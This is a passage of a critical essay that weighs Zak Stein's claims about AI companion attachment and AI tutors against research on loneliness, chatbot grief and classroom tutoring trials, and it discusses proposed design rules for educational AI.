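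The chats also showed that people describe their own use poorly. Only 12 percent of users named companionship as their main purpose, but about half described the chatbot as something like a friend or partner, and more than 80 percent of the donated sessions centered on emotional or social support. Surveys that only ask people why they use chatbots will therefore miss much of their use for companionship.

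Because Zhang's team measured everything at about the same time, their results can't show whether confiding in chatbots makes people unhappy or unhappy people are more likely to confide in chatbots. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* cites studies in which people with anxious or avoidant attachment styles were more likely to engage emotionally with AI, which also suggests that the problems may begin before the chatbot use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) improves on this by questioning Character.AI users twice. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. This is close to what Stein predicts, although something else, such as a breakup or a move, could still explain both the companionship and the lower well-being.

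De Freitas and colleagues found the opposite in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025). In their experiments, talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube. The relief also appeared in a week-long study. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, suggests that companions could save lives by relieving loneliness.

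These findings are compatible. AI companionship, which Zhang calls a "social snack", could relieve loneliness in the moment while making a person's social life worse overall. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign people to months of companionship or none. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a partial test in 2025, when they had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants who used it most ended up lonelier and socialized less. However, the researchers randomized only the kind of conversation and whether it was by voice or text. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so the result for heavy use has the same weakness as Zhang's.

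*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) found signs of both benefit and harm among users of Replika, one of the oldest companion apps. The study analyzed Reddit posts using methods meant to isolate cause and effect, and included interviews with 18 users. After they started using a companion, people wrote more about grief and about other people, but also more about loneliness, depression and suicide. In the interviews, users said the app comforted them and let them rehearse social situations, but some came to rely on it too much.

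None of this establishes that users form attachments in Bowlby's sense, in which losing the other person causes distress that a replacement can't easily relieve. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* covers eight studies of emotional dependence, of which only three approached the problem as attachment. The other five used an addiction framework. De Freitas's later work on grief is better evidence. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that De Freitas and his colleagues classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the thirty days before and after two updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent after Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, and from 20 to 33 percent after GPT-5 arrived in ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else", and 15 to 20 percent of the posts about such a loss also mentioned mental health.

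Customers complain about most updates, but they don't usually mourn. The reaction was stronger for Replika, as one would expect if closeness mattered. De Freitas cautions that the team measured language rather than illness, and that people who post on Reddit about a chatbot are probably unusually devoted to it. He doesn't consider attachment to an AI a problem in itself, because it can make people feel secure, but he worries that a company can take the companion away.

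The evidence for Stein's central claim, which is about preference, is thin. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, surveyed more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one state. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), two to four children in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. In a class of 25, that would be 8 to 16 percent. Some of these children may have had no kind classmates to spend time with, and a single survey can't show how many would have preferred a book or a dog to other children ten years ago.

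Researchers could now test the preference directly with the AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 participants and which includes a score for using AI in place of human contact. The scale appears in the editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, which proposes its own term, "AI attachment dysregulation", for serious and lasting trouble adapting when a particular AI relationship changes. The editorial calls this a proposed distinction, "not an established syndrome", and Stein should be equally careful about the disorder he describes.

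### Leaving a bad relationship

Stein thinks families are wrong to treat heavy chatbot use as an addiction and take the device away, as they often do. He compares attention hacking to substance abuse, but attachment hacking to a bad relationship, in which the person has to leave someone who felt real. He advises relatives to stay in touch, avoid ultimatums, point out the manipulation gradually and expect grief. He also advises them to remember that the person's sense of self has partly formed in conversation with the AI. He acknowledges that no established treatment exists.

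The grief on Reddit makes Stein's advice against sudden removal sensible. Drexel University researchers also found that teenagers' bonds with chatbots can be harder to break than an ordinary habit, according to Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*. But the same teenagers reported lost sleep and falling grades, which fit addiction as well as attachment, and the researchers recommend usage tracking and personal limits. Karen Shen's team at the University of British Columbia likewise describes addictive patterns and partly blames design, in UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026). Someone can be both attached and addicted. Until somebody compares treating the problem as attachment with treating it as addiction, Stein's preference for the first gives families little reason to give up a bedtime limit.

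### A moral panic?

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, rejected the idea of AI psychosis on his podcast in August 2025. "People doing too much research?" he asked, according to Gizmodo's *All-In Podcast Boys Poke Fun at Uber Founder’s ‘AI Psychosis’*. He compared concern about AI psychosis to the moral panic over social media. He accepted that America had a mental health crisis but didn't think AI had caused it.

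Stein replies that the headline cases are widespread and are symptoms of something larger. His reply answers the joke about research, but it assumes that millions of milder cases exist, which is exactly what the critics doubt. But Sacks's comparison is a poor reason to ignore chatbots. If the experiments on Facebook are right, the worry about social media was exaggerated in places but had some basis.

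In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) makes a more careful case against panic. State legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills. Ambrose supports parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, but opposes blanket bans because they would cut children off from useful tools. This position fits Torous's view that some people are at much higher risk than others, but it fits Stein's view less well because harm too mild for a diagnosis will rarely be documented.

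Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 without waiting for the research. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the claims resemble those Meta had settled in August over social media.

### The coalition

Stein responded to the shortage of evidence by co-founding an organization. He, Prinstein, the Human Change Foundation and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology began talks in September 2025. They launched it in February 2026 as the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, with the University of North Carolina and Fairplay among the partners. The name has varied. A correction to the Center for Humane Technology's January interview changed "Coalition" to "Consortium", Fairplay's announcement a month later used "Coalition", and by October the name was the AI Psychological Research Coalition. Dropping "Harms"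 was a good idea, since the word implied a conclusion before the research had begun.

The coalition asks people to describe significant changes in mood, relationships or behavior after prolonged use of AI. This is a reasonable way to find cases, but it will attract people who believe AI harmed them, and it has no comparison group. The coalition also accepts only adults, although Stein worries most about children.

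In October 2026 the coalition held its first conference, at Chapel Hill. Chatterjee (2026), in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, describes a gathering of psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups. According to SmarterArticles, they agreed on seven areas that urgently need research:

- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- cognitive functioning, including learning
- social functioning, including attachment
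- emotion regulation and identity
- overreliance and dependency
- knowledge and information
- human development, especially in children and adolescents

Attachment is only part of one item on this list, so the agenda is considerably broader than Stein's theory.

The coalition describes its literature review as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". Campaigners can bring in families whom academics would never meet and get findings to legislators quickly. But the coalition also plans to coordinate funding opportunities and public relations for both researchers and policy groups, and a speaker from the Future of Life Institute, a partner in the event, told the conference, "We are in a public health emergency." A finding that companions mostly help lonely people would be unwelcome at such a gathering. The organizers intend to update the review as evidence arrives, so readers will be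 able to check whether De Freitas's experiments on loneliness get as much space as the work on harm.

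## AI tutors and the authority of teachers

Stein's case against AI tutors starts with the question of why children learn from anyone. In May 2025, on The Jim Rutt Show's *Zak Stein on K-12 Education in the AI Era*, he answered it with the example of an adult teaching a child to light a fire. Both know that it's getting cold and that only the adult knows how to light one. The child wants to learn and the adult wants to teach. As they work, each is aware that the other is watching the same sparks, which psychologists call joint attention.

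The adult in the story has teacherly authority, which is legitimate because the adult really is more skilled and the child freely accepts this. Stein adds that a good teacher takes responsibility for the child, and that pupils can tell when a teacher thinks about them outside class. Schools complicate this by giving authority to people who may not deserve it. Stein remembers some teachers he would have learned from anywhere and others for whom he only pretended to learn. He thinks a little cynicism about schools is healthy, as long as it doesn't extend to the good teachers.

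Young children are fairly discerning about whom they trust. In 2004 the psychologists Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris showed that preschoolers prefer to learn new words from an adult who has named familiar objects correctly. Kathleen Corriveau and Harris found in 2009 that children start out trusting a teacher they know, but by age five they lose confidence in her if she keeps making mistakes. An AI tutor rarely gets school mathematics wrong, so children should find it accurate. They may also find it attentive. Cynthia Breazeal and colleagues showed in 2016 that children aged three to five would rather learn from a robot that responds to them than from one that moves without responding to them. Stein therefore has good reason to expect children to accept machines as teachers.

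### One child and one tutor

Rutt argued that a chatbot does give a child attention, because it responds to what the child types. Stein asked whether a calculator does too. He thinks attention is limited, and that a parent's attention means something to a child partly because the parent is busy. He also thinks speaking creates obligations. If he promises to bring Rutt a glass of water next week and forgets, he has let Rutt down, but a chatbot that makes a mistake has only malfunctioned.

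Suppose a ten-year-old girl gets an AI tutor to help with fractions. It remembers yesterday's mistakes and never hurries her, unlike her teacher, who has thirty pupils. It can answer questions about anything, so she starts asking it whether a friend is angry with her. Stein calls such a machine "oracular" because it seems to know everything, as parents do to a small child. It praises her, and soon she shows it her work before she shows her father.

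Normally, Stein says, she would come to imagine her father's reaction whenever she was about to do something wrong. Psychoanalysts call this introjection. Now she imagines the tutor's reaction instead, although nobody is there to approve or disapprove. By eighteen she finds human teachers slow and doesn't see why she should answer to them.

No study has followed a child through all these steps. The later ones happen only if the tutor replaces people, and a girl whose father asks about her homework may never use the tutor for more than fractions. Many children never start using an AI tutor. In *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, Susanna Loeb, who directs a tutoring research center at Stanford, says that "the take-up is very low." A mother in New Mexico said her son looked at Amira, a reading tutor with a purple-haired avatar, and refused to begin.

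### The personhood conferral problem

Stein (2024) sets out the philosophy behind this in *The Personhood Conferral Problem*, a paper for a symposium in Sydney. He asks whether people should grant machines the social standing of persons, and what happens if they get this wrong. His example is a household robot that works so well that the children prefer it to any person.

He relies on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to say something is to take on commitments. Stein's argument runs roughly as follows:

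1. A person is a language user whom other people have brought up to answer for what they say and do.
2. Saying something, as opposed to producing words, creates commitments. A shopkeeper who hangs up a "closed" sign and keeps selling owes people an explanation.
3. Communities confer the status of a person by holding someone to such commitments. This works because people need to belong and fear losing the respect of others.
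4. A machine's words are merely the effects of causes. A calculator that displays 4 has committed itself to nothing, and correcting a chatbot is a repair, not a reproach.
5. A machine therefore can't answer for its words, and it is a mistake to treat it as a person.
6. Children become persons through years of mutual commitment with people.
7. If machines take over that upbringing, children may never become able to take part in science, government or other shared work.

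He concludes that society should keep machines that imitate people away from children, and that companies should have to prove their products safe.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Human brains also work by cause and effect, so Stein has to explain why that rules out commitment in a machine but not in a brain. Pointing out that today's chatbots have no need to belong wouldn't be enough, because he claims that no machine could ever qualify. The third premise is also a problem for him, because if communities confer the status, they could confer it on a machine, much as the law treats corporations as persons. Stein calls corporate personhood a catastrophic error, but courts make corporations keep their contracts, so an entity can be answerable without caring what anyone thinks of it.

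His definition also leaves out newborn babies, who can't be held responsible for anything but whom it is plainly wrong to hurt. So moral consideration must rest on something else, most obviously the capacity to suffer. Philosophers who take the moral status of AI seriously often base their arguments on this capacity. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic chance some AI systems will become conscious, or able to act on their own goals, in the near future, and that companies should prepare for this.

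Stein's warning about children doesn't depend on proving them wrong. Dogs can suffer, but that doesn't make them fit to raise children. John Danaher, whom Stein cites as an opponent, poses a more serious challenge. He argues that we know our friends only through their behavior, so a robot that consistently behaved like a friend could be one. If he is right, the girl's bond with her tutor isn't the delusion Stein says it is. The bond could still be bad for her, because the company could change or withdraw the tutor and she might see less of other people.

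The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues both that some future AI systems could deserve rights and that companies shouldn't build systems that mislead users about whether they have feelings.

### What the trials measure

Stein judges whether a tool has made someone more capable by what they can do once it is taken away. An exoskeleton fails this test because its wearer is no stronger after taking it off, unlike someone who has lifted weights. Rutt learned to fly without GPS, so he could still navigate if it failed. Stein, who is dyslexic, says a pocket spell checker he had from Radio Shack as a boy made him smarter. But he also says he wouldn't be where he is without a spell checker, so by his own test it was partly an exoskeleton, though still worth having.

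Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran this test with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld answers, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the hint version by 127 percent. When the students then took an exam without AI, the ordinary chatbot's users scored 17 percent lower than students who had practised without AI. The hint version largely prevented this harm but didn't improve exam scores. In *AI Tutors*, Bailey argues for the technology and Warner against it, but even Bailey takes this trial as a reason for caution.

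Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) got a much better result in a trial with 194 physics students. Each student studied one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around problems and discussion. They learned about twice as much with the tutor, in a median of 49 minutes compared with 60 in class. But the students were Harvard undergraduates, and they took the tests straight after the lessons. Bailey appears to list this trial twice, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

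*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) compares Google's LearnLM with human tutors. Whenever one of 165 pupils in British secondary schools asked for help with mathematics online, the platform randomly assigned either LearnLM or a human tutor. Pupils did at least as well with LearnLM. However, human tutors checked all of LearnLM's messages before pupils saw them, so the trial can't show how it would have done alone. The tutors did send about three quarters of its drafts with little or no change.

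The largest school trial of 2026 took place in Sierra Leone. According to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Google's researchers and their partners randomly assigned 48 mathematics classrooms either to use Gemini's Guided Learning in half their lessons for eight weeks or to continue as usual. Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, calls the gains "huge". The analysis left out about a fifth of the 1,763 pupils who enrolled, and Google makes the product, so an independent replication would be useful. The pupils worked in pairs rather than alone with the tutor, toward goals their teacher had set, and then discussed the work as a class, which is close to what Stein recommends.

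Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues found less encouraging results when they added an AI tutor to a mathematics program for American middle schoolers. The tutor helped only when pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, and only with material they had practised. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes one study in which AI practice may have helped struggling middle schoolers and another in which an AI assistant lowered college students' grades.

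Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, drew on a collection of 1,686 papers and identified only 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect, 42 of them about tools for students. Schwartz covered the review for Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026). Students tended to learn more when AI explained material than when it did their work, but neither use helped consistently.

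Deming, an economist at Harvard, is more optimistic. Of the 75 studies he counted, 49 were broadly positive, 16 mixed or null, and 10 negative. Because researchers sometimes leave failures unpublished, he also looked at 14 studies whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, and found nearly the same share of successes. That is reassuring, although a simple count gives a small laboratory study the same weight as a trial in 48 classrooms. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of summaries of this research. The summaries had all favored AI, and the audit found serious flaws in them.

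These trials test Stein's claim that AI weakens thinking. He appears to be right about tools that give students answers and wrong about AI tutors in general, at least over a few weeks. The Harvard students also learned physics from an AI tutor that, on his account, paid them no attention, so a pupil can learn a topic without a teacher's authority. But Walker and colleagues found no evidence on how routine use of AI for learning affects children's social and emotional development, which is Stein's main worry. The studies also don't show whether gains in learning last.

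Two studies in their review bear more directly on authority. Sungu and colleagues gave secondary-school teachers in Turkey an AI tool. The teachers mostly used it to generate teaching materials, which they barely edited. Their students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the AI. Stein would say that pupils notice when a teacher stops investing in them, but duller worksheets could have had the same effect. Morris and Maes gave adults identical feedback, labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. People engaged somewhat more with the "human" feedback, but the difference could be due to chance.

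### Children who have no tutor

Rutt's best teacher taught him biology in tenth grade. Rutt asked why every tenth grader shouldn't have an AI equivalent, especially in schools where the real teacher struggles to keep order. He pointed out that software costs almost nothing to copy. Stein replied that part of the teacher's appeal was that he was a real adult who had made his way in the world and still thought as he did. Stein would rather use technology to produce more such teachers. That may be the better long-term plan, but it doesn't help a pupil who is failing algebra now.

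The case for access is strongest in poor countries. Bailey cites Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils in Ghana used over WhatsApp for an hour a week. It cost about $5 per pupil, and he equates the gain with an extra year of learning. The pupils used Rori on top of their normal lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra hour of practice. Even so, a year of human tutoring would cost most schools more than $5 per pupil. An AI tutor can also help a pupil who is too embarrassed to ask a question in class.

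Some advocates want AI to do much more than fill in where students have no tutor. Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship* describes a proposal by Hollis Robbins, an American university administrator, to have AI teach all general education courses while some teachers stay on as mentors.

Stein doubts that the companies behind social media should sell products to fix problems they helped cause. He told Rutt that today's AI tools are making children's situation worse. When Rutt asked how he knew, Stein cited statistics on social media, and Rutt rightly answered that nobody yet knows this about chatbots. Stein then asked why these companies deserve the benefit of the doubt. Their record is a good reason to demand testing before schools adopt a product, but it doesn't show that the product is harmful.

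Rutt also suggested that families and communities could soon run their own tutors and escape the big companies. Stein called this an "auto cult generator", because a group could use such a tutor to indoctrinate its children.

In the 2024 paper, Stein argues that non-commercial educational AI can carry risks equivalent to those of commercial products, depending on its design. The topics of The Great Simplification's *AI's Unseen Risks* (2025) include "AI colonialism" and replacing educational relief work with AI. Such replacement raises the fear that rich children will keep their teachers while poor children get machines. However, a child in Ghana who uses AI to practise mathematics for an hour a week and otherwise spends her time with people is in little danger of being raised by a machine, and Stein's design rules would probably permit a tool like that.

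### A mathematics tutor built to Stein's rules

Stein wants to restrict educational AI, not abolish it. His main rules, from The Jim Rutt Show, the 2024 paper and the Center for Humane Technology's summary of his views, are:

- A tool should teach one subject and decline to discuss others.
- It should be less engaging than the people around the child.
- People, not the machine, should give praise.
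- It should work through technique, such as well-chosen exercises, and not through simulated intimacy.
- It should have no human-like persona and should not call itself "I".
- Nobody under 18 should use AI that closely imitates a person.
- Its maker should have a legal duty to act in the user's interests, as a trustee does.

He also wants companies to study what long use does to the brain, and to avoid addictive designs.

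Suppose a twelve-year-old boy is using an AI tutor with no name or face, and he writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The tutor shows two bars of equal length, one cut into halves and the other into thirds, and has him cut both into pieces of the same size. He cuts them into sixths and gets 5/6. The tutor marks this correct, without expressing pride, and gives him another problem. When he types that his parents are fighting, it displays a message that it only covers mathematics and shows him how to reach the school counselor. After three correct answers in a row, it ends the exercise and notifies his teacher that he can now add fractions with different denominators. She congratulates him. The company that provides the tutor is not allowed to sell the record of his mistakes or secretly experiment on him.

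Some evidence supports parts of this design. Lim and colleagues, in the Stanford review, found that American pupils started and finished more assignments when their teachers received AI summaries of the class's work, although scores didn't improve. Langreo (2026) reports in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* that a human tutor's involvement is a key factor in whether AI-assisted tutoring works. Leaving out the machine's encouragement might also do little harm. Cao and colleagues found that college students learned more from immediate answers and explanations than from encouragement followed by hints, though the study can't separate the effect of the encouragement from that of delaying the answers.

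The rule against personas addresses the risk that children will become attached to chatbots, which schools tend to overlook. Brookings' *5 lessons from teachers on the risks of anthropomorphic AI* warns that chatbots which express sympathy, or ask users to wait while they "think", can win children's trust and affection. Arizona State University's *Designing AI responsibly for youth starts with systems design* says that official guidance on educational AI rarely covers one-sided attachment to a chatbot.

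The rules would have drawbacks. A teacher who spends one minute praising each of thirty pupils uses up half an hour of the lesson. A child studying alone at night would get no praise. A boy who would tell a chatbot about trouble at home, but would never go to a counselor, would lose the only outlet he was willing to use. Making the tutor boring could also reduce learning. In a small trial by Heldreth and colleagues, American high-school students enjoyed an interactive tutor more than a digital textbook and remembered more several days later. Many twelve-year-olds would find almost any software more engaging than their teacher, so Stein would do better to limit features that keep children online after the work is done.

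An age limit of 18 would allow the fraction tutor but rule out the talking, laughing tutors that Bailey looks forward to. It would also keep a seventeen-year-old from using a general chatbot that might explain chemistry well, and enforcing it would probably require checking everyone's age. *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (Langreo, 2026) reports that the effects can depend on a child's age and the skills they are developing, so a single cutoff seems crude. Stein's case for strict limits is stronger for early childhood, when children find it hardest to tell a simulated person from a real one.

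The Center accepts that tools built this way would be less profitable. Rutt objects that parents would still buy whichever tutor got their children into Princeton, so a company that followed the rules voluntarily would lose customers to one that didn't. The legal duty is meant to prevent this by binding every company. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen have criticized a similar proposal for social media, because managers already owe duties to shareholders, who profit when users stay online. The conflict would be milder for a tutor that schools pay for by the year, since its maker earns nothing extra when children use it longer.
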